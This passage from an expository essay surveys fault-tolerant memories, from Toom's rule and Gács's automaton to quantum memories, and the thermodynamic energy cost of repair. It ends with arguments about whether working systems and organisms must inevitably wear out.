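An obvious choice, a majority vote among each cell and its four neighbours, does not work well. A cell at the corner of a square island of 1s has two neighbours inside the island and two outside, so its own vote keeps it at 1, and without noise the square never shrinks. Noise that favours neither value wears the square away, but this takes about n² steps for a square n cells wide. If the noise favours 1s, large islands grow.

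In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Toom proved that a lopsided vote succeeds. Under Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. This removes an island of 1s surrounded by 0s. The island fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle at its south-west corner. A cell outside the triangle never has both its northern and its eastern neighbour inside, so at least two of its three votes are 0 and it stays at 0. A cell on the sloping north-east edge has both of these neighbours outside, so it turns to 0. The triangle therefore loses one diagonal at every step. A square of 10 by 10 cells has 19 diagonals, so it disappears in 19 steps.

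An island twice as wide takes only twice as long to remove. Weak noise slows the removal but doesn't stop it, even if all the noise favours the island. Gács reports that in simulations the rule tolerates fault rates of up to about 6%.

The proof works by counting the ways in which a cell can go wrong. If a cell is wrong at some time, one can trace the error back to a connected pattern of earlier faults. There are at most cᵏ possible patterns with k faults, for some constant c, and each has probability at most εᵏ. The chance that the cell is wrong is therefore at most

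cε + (cε)² + (cε)³ + …

If cε = 0.1, this adds up to about 11%. The bound doesn't depend on time, so it holds at every step, and the majority of cells stays correct forever.

This permanence has been proved only for an infinite grid. Noise will eventually wipe out any particular patch of such a grid, but the cells around it are mostly correct and restore it. On a finite grid, noise will eventually corrupt so many cells at once that no correct surroundings remain. Gács notes that the lifetime grows exponentially with the width of the grid. A larger grid can therefore last longer, with no fixed maximum, but no finite grid can hold information forever. The same is true of every other "permanent" memory in this section.

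### One dimension and the positive rates conjecture

Toom's rule relies on the geometry of the plane. In a single row of cells, an island of 1s has two ends, and a cell at either end has 1s on one side and 0s on the other, so the nearby cells don't show which side is the island. Under majority voting, the ends wander at random and take infinitely long on average to meet, while new islands keep appearing.

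For such reasons, many researchers believed the *positive rates conjecture*, which holds that every one-dimensional automaton forgets its initial state if noise gives every change of state a positive probability. Lawrence Gray proved this in the 1980s for two-state rules that depend only on nearest neighbours and are monotonic, meaning that changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0.

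Gács (1986) refuted the general conjecture by working out an idea that Georgii Kurdyumov had sketched in 1978. Gács's automaton groups its cells into blocks called colonies. Each cell stores its address within the colony and a clock reading, which together determine its next task. The whole colony simulates a single cell of a second automaton and stores that cell's state redundantly, so one isolated fault does no harm. The simulated cells form colonies of their own, which simulate a third automaton, and so on without end.

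Each level is more reliable than the one below. If faults have probability ε, a simulated cell goes wrong only when two faults occur close together, which has a probability of roughly ε². At the next level the probability is roughly ε⁴, and then ε⁸. A fault rate of one in a thousand would become one in a million, then one in 10¹², then one in 10²⁴. These figures don't account for the many ways two faults can coincide, so in practice ε has to start much smaller.

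The organisation exists only in the states of the cells, so noise damages it too. A fault can give a cell a wrong address or clock reading, and a burst of faults can destroy part of a colony. In Gács's design, incomplete colonies erase themselves and their neighbours then rebuild them. A finite row has room for only a limited number of levels, so its highest level always has some chance of failing.

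Surprisingly, storing a single bit in one dimension seems to take all the machinery needed for reliable computation in general. *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025) reports that the automaton is so complicated that even simulating it has proved prohibitively difficult. The original conjecture may still hold in some form for simple systems. *Ergodicity without monotonicity* (2026) notes that the question is open for two-state cells whose updates depend only on their own state and that of one neighbour.

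### New memories in two dimensions

For decades Toom's rule was almost the only simple example of a robust memory, but it now appears to be one of many. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved a criterion for majority votes among cells in a 3-by-3 block. If all cells update together, the vote makes a robust memory exactly when rotating the voting region by 180 degrees changes its shape. This explains why Toom's lopsided vote works and the symmetrical five-cell vote doesn't.

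They also searched for other kinds of rule. There are 2⁵¹² two-state rules for a 3-by-3 block, far too many to check, so they trained small neural networks to remove islands of errors and then converted the networks into rules. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, none of which was a majority vote. One of them retains information only when there is noise. Without noise, small islands of errors get stuck, but a moderate amount of noise favouring the opposite value makes them unstable.

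In simulations, one of the lopsided five-cell voting rules tolerated random resets of up to about 26% of cells per step, compared with about 14% for Toom's rule. (Half of these resets leave the cell unchanged.) The chance of losing the bit during a run scaled roughly as (p/p_c)^(1.3L), where p is the noise level, p_c the threshold and L the width of the grid. At half the threshold noise, making the grid ten cells wider would reduce that chance by a factor of about 8,000.

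The squeezing codes of Lake and Ro remove errors by spreading 0s north and south in one step and 1s east and west in the next. An island of 0s therefore grows taller and narrower until its width reaches zero, while an island of 1s is flattened. An island may grow in area before it disappears, whereas under Toom's rule its area never grows.

These codes are also "fluctuation-stabilised", meaning that they work because of local variations, which usually disrupt order. A standard approximation in physics leaves out these variations by replacing each cell's surroundings with an average, and so predicts that squeezing codes cannot retain information. The variations matter less in higher dimensions, where each cell has more neighbours, so one squeezing code seems to work in two dimensions but not in three.

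Many of these proofs assume that all cells update at the same moment, which requires a perfectly reliable clock shared by the whole grid. One of the four types of squeezing code that Lake and Ro studied loses its memory without a clock even when there is no noise. The other three kept their memory in simulations without a clock, and *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (Chakraborty and Lee, 2026) later proved that one of them does so. The proof divides space and time into large blocks and shows that, apart from rare errors, the random updates within a block remove damage at least as well as a clocked rule that satisfies Toom's theorem. It holds even if the two kinds of update happen at different rates. Gray had already proved that Toom's rule can keep its memory without a clock, and Gács had done the same for the one-dimensional automaton, but Chakraborty and Lee's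 method covers rules that Gray's proof could not.

### Quantum memories

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, is harder to protect because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and because noise can disturb a qubit's phase as well as flip it. Quantum codes therefore spread the state of one qubit over many particles. Most schemes also rely on an outside computer to work out which errors occurred and correct them.

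*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) removes the need for an outside computer by combining the ideas of Toom and Gács. Each site stores its supposed position and time in non-quantum registers, which determine what correction it performs next on the quantum data. Toom's rule repairs the registers. Each block of sites simulates one site of a larger automaton with the same rule, as in Gács's hierarchy. If the noise is below a threshold, the memory's lifetime grows without limit as the system gets larger, but a system of any finite size eventually loses the stored information.

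Their proof assumes a shared clock, and they only outline a version without one. According to *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes* (Drechsler, Oreg and Aharonov, 2026), nobody has yet proved, in any number of dimensions, that a quantum memory can work without a clock and with the same unchanging rule everywhere, except when heat is the only source of noise.

If heat is the only source of noise, a memory may need no power. *A passive self-correcting quantum memory in three dimensions* (Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lin, 2026) describes a design that starts with a small code and enlarges it repeatedly, alternately doubling the energy needed for bit-flip errors and for phase errors. An error that destroys the stored information must then overcome an energy barrier that grows with the size of the system. Below a certain temperature, such errors are so unlikely that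 the memory's lifetime grows exponentially with a power of the number of qubits. Earlier designs of this kind needed at least four spatial dimensions.

Drechsler and colleagues doubt that heat would be the only noise in practice. The known designs require forces that act on four or more particles at once, so engineers would have to imitate them with other hardware, which would have its own kinds of noise. If some of that noise scrambles qubits outright, a system that cannot remove the resulting entropy can hold information only for a time proportional to the logarithm of its size. *Robust Quantum Memory in Thermal Equilibrium* (2026) leaves open whether any three-dimensional design could keep an exponential lifetime if its forces differed slightly from the plan.

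### When the noise breaks the assumptions

These proofs use simplified error probabilities. Von Neumann called it unrealistic to assume that every component has the same constant chance of failing, because that chance may depend on the component's inputs, history and environment, and may change over time.

Toom's theorem allows some correlation between faults. It requires only that, for any k chosen places and times, the chance of faults at all of them is at most εᵏ. A power surge that corrupts the whole grid violates this condition, because it makes a million simultaneous faults as likely as one. Such a surge is a common-mode risk, like the comet in the last section, and adding more cells does not protect against it.

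The noise must also be weak enough, but reducing it doesn't always help. In *A Perturbed Cellular Automaton with Two Phase Transitions for the Ergodicity*, Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025) built an automaton that loses its stored information at very low noise, keeps it at a somewhat higher level and loses it again when noise is high. They added a counter to every cell of Gács's automaton, and each counter periodically causes an error. Occasional faults send out signals that synchronise the counters they pass. When noise is rare, long stretches of counters stay synchronised and their errors occur together. More noise puts the counters out of step, and Gács's automaton can correct the scattered errors that result.

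*Undecidable quantum storage* (Douglas and Mghirbi, 2026) describes quantum circuits that switch infinitely often between keeping and losing a stored qubit as the noise rate falls towards zero. Each circuit samples its own noise and uses the result to choose which program to run. If the program halts, the circuit erases the qubit. Predicting from the noise rate whether the qubit lasts therefore means solving Turing's halting problem, which no general method can do. These circuits are deliberately contrived, and the noise rates are extremely small. A version without the erasure mechanism stores a qubit on a one-dimensional ring at every sufficiently low noise rate, but the qubit's guaranteed lifetime grows only in proportion to the length of the ring.

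Some memories also depend on evenly balanced noise. In the two-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, a bit can last for a time that grows exponentially with the magnet's width, provided nothing favours either direction. Chakraborty and Lee explain that even a weak magnetic field limits the lifetime, however large the magnet, although the limit may be very high. Toom's rule and the squeezing codes do not have this weakness.

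Finally, all these memories are assumed to have only temporary faults, which change a cell's state but leave it able to apply the rule correctly afterwards. Gács studied temporary faults partly because he expected the methods to carry over to permanent ones, but permanent faults accumulate. If each cell has a one in a billion chance per step of breaking for good, about 5% of cells will be broken after 50 million steps, whatever the size of the grid. A memory made of such cells can therefore last indefinitely only if something replaces the broken ones.

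## The energy cost of repair

Correcting errors and replacing broken parts both take energy. A memory that never needed repair would not need this energy, and a memory that is very hard to change comes closest to that.

### Storage that needs no repair

Physicists often picture a stored bit as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The bit is 0 if the ball lies in the left valley and 1 if it lies in the right one. Heat constantly jostles the ball, and very occasionally a jolt carries it over the hill between them. The average time before this happens is

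τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/kT),

where ΔE is the energy barrier (the height of the hill), T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and τ₀ is roughly the time between jolts. If τ₀ is 10⁻¹² seconds, a barrier of about 1.75 electronvolts protects a bit for ten billion years at room temperature. That is about half the energy of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

Because the formula is exponential, raising the barrier by another 0.06 electronvolts makes the lifetime ten times longer. Heat shortens the lifetime, so the barrier that protects the bit for ten billion years at room temperature would protect it for only about 400 years at 127 °C.

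de Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*, used this formula to design a disk that could outlast the human race. They allowed one bit in 100,000 to go wrong, since error-correcting codes can easily handle that many, and assumed a nanosecond between jolts. Storage for a million years then needs a barrier of 63 kT, and storage for a billion years needs only 70 kT.

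De Vries and colleagues made a test sample that stored its pattern as tungsten lines sealed in silicon nitride. To imitate a million years of ageing, they heated it to 200 °C for about an hour and saw no damage under an electron microscope. Four hours at 1,100 °C, which a hot spot in a house fire can reach, destroyed it. They assumed that the energy barrier is the same at high temperatures and that a single jump over it flips a bit. The test also doesn't cover dangers other than heat, such as theft, meteor impacts and the Sun's future expansion into a red giant, all of which they mention.

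A barrier can also come from many parts acting together, as in the Ising magnet of the last section. Heat can reverse the magnet's stored bit only by building a reversed region about as large as the magnet. *Can long-range interactions stabilize quantum memory at nonzero temperature?* (2015) explains that the energy this takes grows with the region's surface, so a larger magnet has a higher barrier.

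Passive memories produce some entropy as they slowly lose their data, but the total is limited however long that takes. *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise* (Tanabe, 2026) puts the limit at Mk ln 2 for a memory of M bits that starts in its lowest-energy state. An actively repaired memory has no such limit, because it produces entropy for as long as the repairs continue.

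Passive storage has three drawbacks. It doesn't last forever, because any finite barrier leaves a constant chance of failure per unit time. It can't undo damage, because once a stored value has flipped, the barrier protects the wrong value as firmly as it protected the right one. It is also hard to rewrite, which matters most for agents because they have to change their memory as they learn and act. The disk designed by de Vries and colleagues, for example, can be written only once.

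A device can lower the barrier while it writes and then raise it again, but doing this quickly wastes work. Boyd, Patra and colleagues (2018), in *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing*, worked out how to reshape the energy landscape to erase a bit accurately in any chosen time. With their method, the wasted work is proportional to the speed of erasure and to the bit's designed lifetime. Erasing a bit designed to last a thousand times longer would therefore waste about a thousand times more work if done in the same time.

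### Landauer's bound

Even an infinitely slow erasure has a minimum cost. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a device resets it to 0 whatever its value was. The bit had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which means that they must absorb heat of at least

kT ln 2.

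*Landauer's bound*, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) points out that a device operating exactly at the bound creates no new entropy and only moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings. But Boyd and colleagues note that a device can reach the bound only by working infinitely slowly.

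How engineers control a device can raise the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Present computers run on clock pulses that look the same forwards and backwards in time. Wimsatt and colleagues show that under such control, erasing a random bit with a small error probability ε takes at least about ½ kT ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. They quote 66 kT for memory chips that make about one error in 10²² writes, although this formula gives about 25 kT. Both figures are far above Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT and far below what real chips use. Control signals that are not symmetrical in time could avoid this extra energy use.

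### Why repair has to discard entropy

Correcting an error erases information. Suppose a memory holds three copies of a bit, and noise has flipped at most one of them. Either all three copies are right, or the first, second or third is wrong. A majority vote turns these four possible states into the same one, which erases the information about which copy, if any, had flipped. Landauer's bound applies to that erasure.

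The size of the cost depends on how much entropy the noise adds. A bit that flips with probability p gains

h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of entropy, which is about 0.081 for p = 0.01. A million such bits gain about 81,000 bits of entropy in each round. Returning all of them to their original state releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules of heat at room temperature. This is a tiny amount, but the memory has to pay it again in every round.

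A reversible operation never turns two different states into the same one, so its input can always be worked out from its output and Landauer's bound does not apply. Charles Bennett, Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that reversible operations can in principle carry out any computation with almost no dissipation.

A majority vote can be made reversible too. *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, by Boykin and Roychowdhury, describes a gate that does this with three input bits and three output bits. The first output is the majority value, and the other two record which input, if any, disagreed. For example, 110 becomes 101, where the first 1 is the majority and 01 means that the third input disagreed. The gate moves the effect of the noise into the two extra bits but does not remove it.

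Each repair uses clean bits, and resetting them for the next repair erases information. In Boykin and Roychowdhury's reversible design, repairing a bit stored as three copies takes six newly reset bits. If resets are perfect, the design works as long as gates fail less than once in 108 operations. Near this threshold, so many bits need resetting that the design no longer saves energy compared with ordinary logic.

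### Reversible machines without fresh bits

A noisy machine that never resets its bits loses information very quickly. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, by Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, defines the information in a string of bits as the number of bits minus their entropy, so a million bits with known values hold a million bits of information and a million random bits hold none. A reversible step rearranges the possible states, which leaves this information unchanged. If noise then flips each bit with probability p, the information shrinks to at most (1 − 2p)² of its previous value.

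After m steps, n bits therefore hold at most n(1 − 2p)²ᵐ bits of information. With p = 0.01, each step multiplies this limit by 0.9604, so a million bits hold less than one bit of information after about 342 steps. A billion bits take about 513 steps to reach that point, so making the machine a thousand times larger adds only about 171 steps to its life.

A machine that stores clean bits at the start and uses them up gradually needs an enormous reserve, because noise also corrupts the bits that are waiting. Aharonov and colleagues describe a scheme that begins with 3ᵈ copies of every bit and discards two thirds of them at each of d steps. Lasting 342 steps this way would take about 10¹⁶³ copies of each bit. They also prove that the size of any such machine must grow exponentially with the number of steps for its output to be better than random noise.

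The limit disappears if the computer can receive fresh bits set to zero during the computation, but the entropy of those bits has already been removed elsewhere. It also disappears if noise affects only the gates and not the bits waiting to be used, because a reserve of clean bits then stays clean.

*Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) extends the limit to reversible cellular automata on an infinite grid. This case is harder because entropy that builds up in one region might escape into the cells around it. But noise adds entropy throughout a region, while entropy can leave only through the boundary. If a large region contains many smaller ones, most of the entropy leaving each small region is still inside the large one, so entropy builds up until every cell is random.

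For a block n cells wide, this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. Information in a cellular automaton travels only a fixed number of cells per step, so no cell has time to receive information from the whole block before that information is lost. Taati therefore thinks it unlikely that such automata can do useful computation at large scales.

On an infinite grid, Toom's rule succeeds where a reversible rule fails because it turns many different error patterns into the same one. Taati leaves open how much irreversibility a computer needs at a given noise level. The theorem also doesn't cover a reversible machine that works on only a few bits at a time and keeps the rest well protected.

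### A limited supply of fresh qubits

If a machine receives clean bits, the rate of supply limits how long it can remember. Baumann, Stein and Linnhoff-Popien (2026), in *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs*, proved this for quantum systems that receive a stream of inputs. In their model, the system replaces k of its qubits with fresh ones at every step, can process all its qubits in any way, and then suffers noise on every qubit. The longest time an input can affect the system's state grows exponentially with k and doesn't depend on the total number of qubits.

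Counting entropy alone doesn't prove this, because a system of a million random qubits and one clean one can still store a bit perfectly until noise strikes the clean one. To protect the bit, the system must spread it over many qubits in a coordinated way, which the proof shows requires a certain amount of order. Noise destroys order in every qubit, and only the fresh qubits add any, so the amount of order the system can maintain depends on k.

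Baumann and colleagues also describe a system that stores several copies of a bit, writes their majority value onto fresh qubits at each step and discards the old copies. If noise leaves each qubit intact with probability 0.9 per step, the bit lasts more than 300 steps with five fresh qubits per step and more than two million with fifteen. Without the majority vote, the same copies would keep the bit for at most 53 steps.

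Fresh qubits help only if they are used for repair. In simulations of a standard design with one fresh qubit per step, the memory lasted 16 to 18 steps whether the system had three qubits or nine. Replacing more qubits at each step shortened the memory, because each replacement also erased whatever the old qubit had stored.

In this model, storing information for T steps requires a supply of fresh qubits proportional to log T. This resembles Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem, in which the number of copies must grow with log T. Memories whose lifetime increases with their size, such as Toom's grid, don't contradict this result, because every cell can discard entropy at every step, so a larger grid also discards more.

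An outside computer that measures and corrects the errors can lift the limit, and so can noise that is correlated over time. The surroundings may also reset the qubits. If qubits tend to relax into their lowest-energy state, they lose entropy to the surroundings, and a system with only two fresh qubits per step can store information for a time that grows exponentially with its size.

### Refreshing a single bit

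Computer memory chips prevent some errors by refreshing their bits, which means reading each value and writing it back before it fades. *Cost of remembering a bit of information* (Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues, 2017) studies the least energy this requires. If a bit is pictured as a ball in one of two valleys, the ball's likely position gradually spreads out after the bit is written, and some of the spread eventually reaches the other valley. A refresh narrows the spread again. Reducing its standard deviation from σ₁ to σ₂ releases at least kT ln(σ₁/σ₂) of heat.

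The researchers tested this with a V-shaped cantilever, a springy beam 0.2 millimetres long, with a magnet on its tip and an electromagnet facing it. Heat made the tip tremble. Changing the voltage on the electromagnet stiffened the beam and narrowed the range of the trembling, as a refresh would. They measured the heat released in about 500 runs at each speed of change. The slower the change, the closer the heat came to the theoretical minimum.

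The experiment reproduced the squeezing within one valley, and the results for a whole memory come from calculation. The calculated minimum energy for keeping a bit for a given time, with a given chance of failure, falls towards zero as refreshes become more frequent, because each refresh then has very little spreading to undo. But a memory that is always being refreshed is never available for use, and real refreshes take time. At realistic refresh speeds, friction raises the energy required by orders of magnitude.

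The calculation also gives a limit on the memory's lifetime. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that a refresh can't confine the ball to an arbitrarily small range of positions, so there is always some minimum chance that the ball will cross before the next refresh. Chiuchiù and colleagues consider a micromechanical memory with valleys a nanometre apart, refreshed every 6.6 milliseconds. It can last at most about 2 years if the chance of losing the bit must stay below one in a million, or about 200 years if a chance of one in 10,000 is acceptable.

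These times are how long a very small risk takes to accumulate, so they are much shorter than the typical lifetime. A bit with a one-in-a-million risk of failing over 2 years would last about 2 million years on average. The times also apply to a single bit without error correction, because a refresh that finds the ball in the wrong valley keeps it there. If a perfect voter compared three such bits once a year and reset any bit that disagreed with the other two, the stored value would last more than a trillion years on average. The uncertainty principle therefore limits this way of refreshing one bit, but it does not set a general limit on memory.

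### Capacity and cost under persistent noise

Refreshing takes almost no energy only if the ball can be held in its valley. Tanabe considers a memory in which this is impossible. Noise flips each of its M physical bits at a rate λ, in either direction, and nothing can switch the noise off. A repair mechanism can also flip bits, but each one at a rate of at most r. Which bits it flips can depend on the state of the whole memory, but it has no separate copy of the message.

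What matters is the ratio of repair to noise, ρ = r/λ. Consider one bit whose correct value is known. It goes wrong at rate λ, and when it is wrong, noise and repair together put it right at rate λ + r. In the long run it is wrong for a fraction 1/(2 + ρ) of the time. A real repair mechanism doesn't know the correct values in advance, but Tanabe proves that the same fraction determines how much a large memory can hold. The greatest number of message bits per physical bit is

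R* = 1 − h₂(1/(2 + ρ)),

where h₂ is the entropy function used above. This is the capacity that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, derived for sending messages through a channel that flips the same fraction of bits. If repair is ten times as fast as noise, the capacity is 0.586, so a memory of a million physical bits can hold at most about 586,000 bits of message. At a ratio of 100, the capacity is about 0.92.

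A memory that holds R message bits per physical bit, with R below the capacity, must also produce entropy at a minimum rate. For each physical bit, in units of k and per average time 1/λ between noise flips, the minimum is

Ψ = (1 − 2q) ln[ρ(1 − q) / ((ρ + 2)q − 1)],

where q is the error fraction, below one half, for which h₂(q) = 1 − R. Multiplying Ψ by λkT gives the power that each physical bit must dissipate.

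At a density of 0.5, or two physical bits for each message bit, q is about 0.11. The minimum energy requirement is then 2.59 at a repair ratio of 10, 1.69 at a ratio of 100, and about 1.63 with no limit on repair speed. Faster repair requires less energy because a mechanism that is faster than it needs to be can run almost reversibly. As the density approaches capacity, the mechanism has to run at its maximum rate and almost never in reverse, and the energy requirement rises without limit.

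Using more physical bits for each message bit reduces the energy needed for storage, but only down to a limit. In each average interval between noise flips, storing a message bit dissipates at least 4 ln 2 × (1 + 1/ρ) of heat, in units of kT. Even with unlimited redundancy and very fast repair, this is at least as much heat as erasing four bits at Landauer's bound.

These limits apply to large memories, and small ones can be unreliable. Tanabe analyzed a memory that stored 8 message bits in 16 physical bits, with a repair ratio of 100. The chance of reading the message correctly at any one moment was 98.84%, but the chance that the memory kept giving the same message throughout one average noise interval was only 5.64%. Noise strikes each of the 16 bits about once during that interval, so an error that is unlikely at any given moment has many chances to occur.

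Larger memories do much better. With 40 physical bits, the two figures were 99.92% and 69.46%. Tanabe proves that some code using 512 physical bits keeps the chance of any change during the interval below 10⁻¹⁸. If the density is safely below capacity, the lifetime can grow exponentially with memory size.

The minimum dissipation excludes the energy used by the decoder, which works out the nearest valid message and so decides which bits to flip. In Tanabe's construction, this decision depends on the state of many bits at once, and a chemical version might need an impractical number of different reactions. Dividing the memory into separately repaired blocks makes the task smaller. For about a million physical bits, 128 blocks would be enough for very reliable storage at 27% above the minimum dissipation, and eight larger blocks would reduce this to 8%. Both figures also exclude the decoder's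 energy, so a real memory would use more, but nobody has calculated how much more.

The energy needed to store data also affects which computing speed uses the least energy. Working slowly usually wastes less energy, but the memory then has to hold its data for longer. Tanabe adds the two losses for a simple computer that takes one step after another. If the memory produces half a unit of entropy (0.5k) in the time of the fastest possible step, the lower bound on the total loss is smallest when the computation takes about 2.2 times the shortest possible time. A computer with persistent noise therefore can't keep saving energy by slowing down, unless it can store its data passively or do without stored data.

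### Holding a system away from equilibrium

Organisms must maintain more than messages. Their proteins, for example, tend to clump together, and cells use the fuel molecule ATP to power chaperones, molecules that help prevent this. Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, calculated the least power needed to hold any such system away from equilibrium.

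In their simplest example, two proteins are either separate and working or stuck together and useless. They stick together spontaneously at a rate c, which releases an energy ΔE. Suppose that the cell keeps the working state a times as likely as the useless one, where a is large. The minimum power is then close to

c × (kT ln a + ΔE).

If the proteins would stick together once an hour on average and ΔE is 5 kT, keeping them working 99.9% of the time takes at least 11.9 kT per hour, and 99.9999% of the time takes at least 18.8 kT per hour. Reducing failures a thousandfold therefore raises the minimum power by only 58%. Halving the rate of damage would halve that minimum, which is one reason a frozen bacterium can do without food.

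In general, at a fixed temperature, the minimum power for repair equals the rate at which the system would start losing free energy if repair stopped, just as a pump can keep a leaking tank full only by replacing water as fast as it escapes. Horowitz and colleagues found that repair approaches this minimum only if it acts much faster than the damage, for the same reason that faster repair uses less energy in Tanabe's model. They set no limit on speed and require the system to keep one particular distribution of states, whereas Tanabe limits the speed but allows any arrangement from which the message can be recovered.

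*Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) showed that much the same rule holds for several other kinds of repair, including repair by a separate device that monitors the system and responds to it, and repair by extra chemical reactions that add or remove molecules. If repair takes the system through extra intermediate states, the minimum is smaller in proportion to the time the system spends in them, but the system isn't doing its normal work during that time.

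All these results assume that repair can't change the energies of the states. An engineer who could change them freely could make the desired state the equilibrium state. Horowitz and colleagues note that this would take energy once, and the system would then stay there without using any more. A high barrier similarly saves energy by making the damage extremely slow. Cells often can't use either method, since the energies of their molecules are fixed and the molecules have to keep reacting and moving to work.

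### What endless repair would cost

Repair requires some minimum power above zero for as long as noise persists. For example, a memory at room temperature might hold a million message bits in two million physical bits, with a repair ratio of 10 and one noise flip per physical bit per second. Tanabe's formula gives a minimum dissipation of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts for this memory, or about 0.7 millionths of a joule a year. One kilogram of matter, converted entirely into energy, could supply this for about 10²³ years.

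That time is extremely long but finite. At a steady noise rate and a fixed temperature, the energy needed for repair grows in proportion to time, so endless repair takes an infinite amount of energy. More efficient machinery or more fuel only delays the point when the energy runs out. The memory also needs somewhere to put an infinite amount of waste heat.

The total energy could be finite only if the power needed kept falling fast enough. As with the hazard rates earlier, a decline proportional to 1/t is too slow, but 1/t² is fast enough. A system with a finite store of energy could therefore repair itself forever only if the noise kept weakening or its surroundings kept cooling.

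## Whether working systems must wear out

An endless supply of energy could power repairs forever, but the repairs must also keep up with the damage that a system does to itself by working. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, conjectures that repair cannot keep up with this damage in the long run.

### The Law of Metabolic Rot

In *Imperfect Persistence of Metabolically Active Engines*, Gietelink Oldenziel uses "metabolism" for any use of free energy to do something, so a car engine has a metabolism but a rock does not. The proposed "Law of Metabolic Rot" rests on the premises that every metabolically active engine produces at least some minimum of "dissipation / rot", and that this rot is proportional to the engine's size and complexity and to how much metabolism it carries out. The conclusion is that rot limits how long any engine can last.

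The essay offers these as conjectures, supported by a handful of examples such as rocket, jet and car engines, whose lifespans shorten roughly as their activity rises. The comparison excludes external repair but allows internal repair, and Gietelink Oldenziel expects error correction to help "only so much". Applied naively, the law would stop any large organism from living beyond a few hundred years. The essay doesn't show why internal repair must fall short.

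### Dissipation and damage

Dissipation and damage are different, although the first premise equates them. An electric heater turns all the energy it uses into heat, but nearly all of that heat warms the room and very little damages the heater. Anything that lasts by repair must dissipate energy, but damage, meaning a lasting change that makes the system work less well, builds up only if the system fails to reverse it. *Biological proper time and entropy-cost invariance in cardiac and respiratory lifespan scaling* (2026), a thermodynamic account of ageing, similarly states that disorder accumulates in a body if repair, renewal and the export of entropy don't fully compensate for the entropy it produces.

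Damage need not keep building up, even if new faults appear constantly. Suppose a machine develops five faults a day and repairs 10% of its existing faults each day. The number of faults rises to 50 and stays there, because 10% of 50 is five. The machine is in the same condition after 100 years as after 10.

Real repair has a limited capacity. Models in which repair is always proportional to damage ignore this limit, which *A Nonequilibrium Internal-Time Model of Aging* (2026) identifies as their weakness. Suppose the machine repairs 10D/(50 + D) faults a day when it has D faults, so it always repairs fewer than ten a day. If five new faults appear each day, the total settles at 50. At nine a day it settles at 450, and at 9.9 a day at 4,950. At ten or more a day, it grows without limit.

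If faults also cause further faults, one accident can make them build up faster than they can be repaired. With two new faults a day, plus one for every 20 existing faults, the same machine settles at about 23 faults. But if an accident pushes the number above 87, repair never catches up. The 2026 model predicts something similar in organisms, where damage speeds up and sensitivity to disturbance increases as repair nears its limit. This would explain why some systems deteriorate, but the Law of Metabolic Rot requires all of them to, and nothing in thermodynamics implies that damage must always exceed repair capacity.

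Repair can also fail because damage goes undetected. In *A Control-Theoretic Model of Damage Accumulation and Boundedness in Biological Aging*, Barkman (2026) separates damage that the body can regulate from damage that it cannot detect or correct. In this model, total damage stays bounded only if natural repair outpaces the first kind and engineered treatments limit or remove the second. The need for these treatments follows largely from the definition of the second kind. A system can remove faults it can't detect by replacing its parts on a schedule, whether or not they seem faulty.

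### The price of precise repair

In *Trade-Offs between Cost and Precision and Their Possible Impact on Aging*, the physicist Hildegard Meyer-Ortmanns explores a more detailed reason why ageing might be unavoidable. Meyer-Ortmanns argues that organisms process information, and that processing it more precisely takes more energy. Repair mechanisms also process information, so they make mistakes too. An organism can obtain only so much energy in a given time, which may not be enough to keep errors at a tolerable level.

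One trade-off of this kind is the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, which Andre Barato and Udo Seifert proposed in 2015. A molecular motor or clock running steadily needs at least 2kT/ε² of energy to keep the relative uncertainty in its number of steps down to ε. An uncertainty of 1% requires at least 20,000 kT, and 0.1% requires at least two million kT.

Repair doesn't always require so much energy. In the protein example of the last section, a thousandfold reduction in failures raised the minimum power by only 58%. Repair machinery can also work without being perfect, since von Neumann's circuits and Toom's rule both correct errors using parts that make errors, provided the error rate is below a threshold. Meyer-Ortmanns's argument therefore gives a reason to expect ageing in organisms that can't put enough energy into precise repair, but it doesn't show that every organism is in that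 position.

### Size, complexity and activity

The law's second premise fits some comparisons between animals but not others. Within a group such as mammals, large and small species have roughly the same number of heartbeats in a lifetime. This supports a link between activity and wear, but it contradicts the link with size, because large mammals generally live longer and their hearts beat more slowly.

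*Thermodynamic Parametrisation of the Vertebrate Lifetime Cycle Invariant* (2026) tries to connect the heartbeat count to ageing. In its model, internal entropy builds up at a constant rate γ and slows the heart, so that the heart rate after t years is

f(t) = f₀ exp(−αγt),

where f₀ is the youthful rate and α measures how sensitive the heart is to damage. Both α and γ have to come from measurements of each species, so the model doesn't explain why damage accumulates. It also has an odd consequence. The animal dies when it reaches a fixed number of heartbeats, and a slower heart takes longer to reach it, so an animal that accumulated damage faster would live longer.

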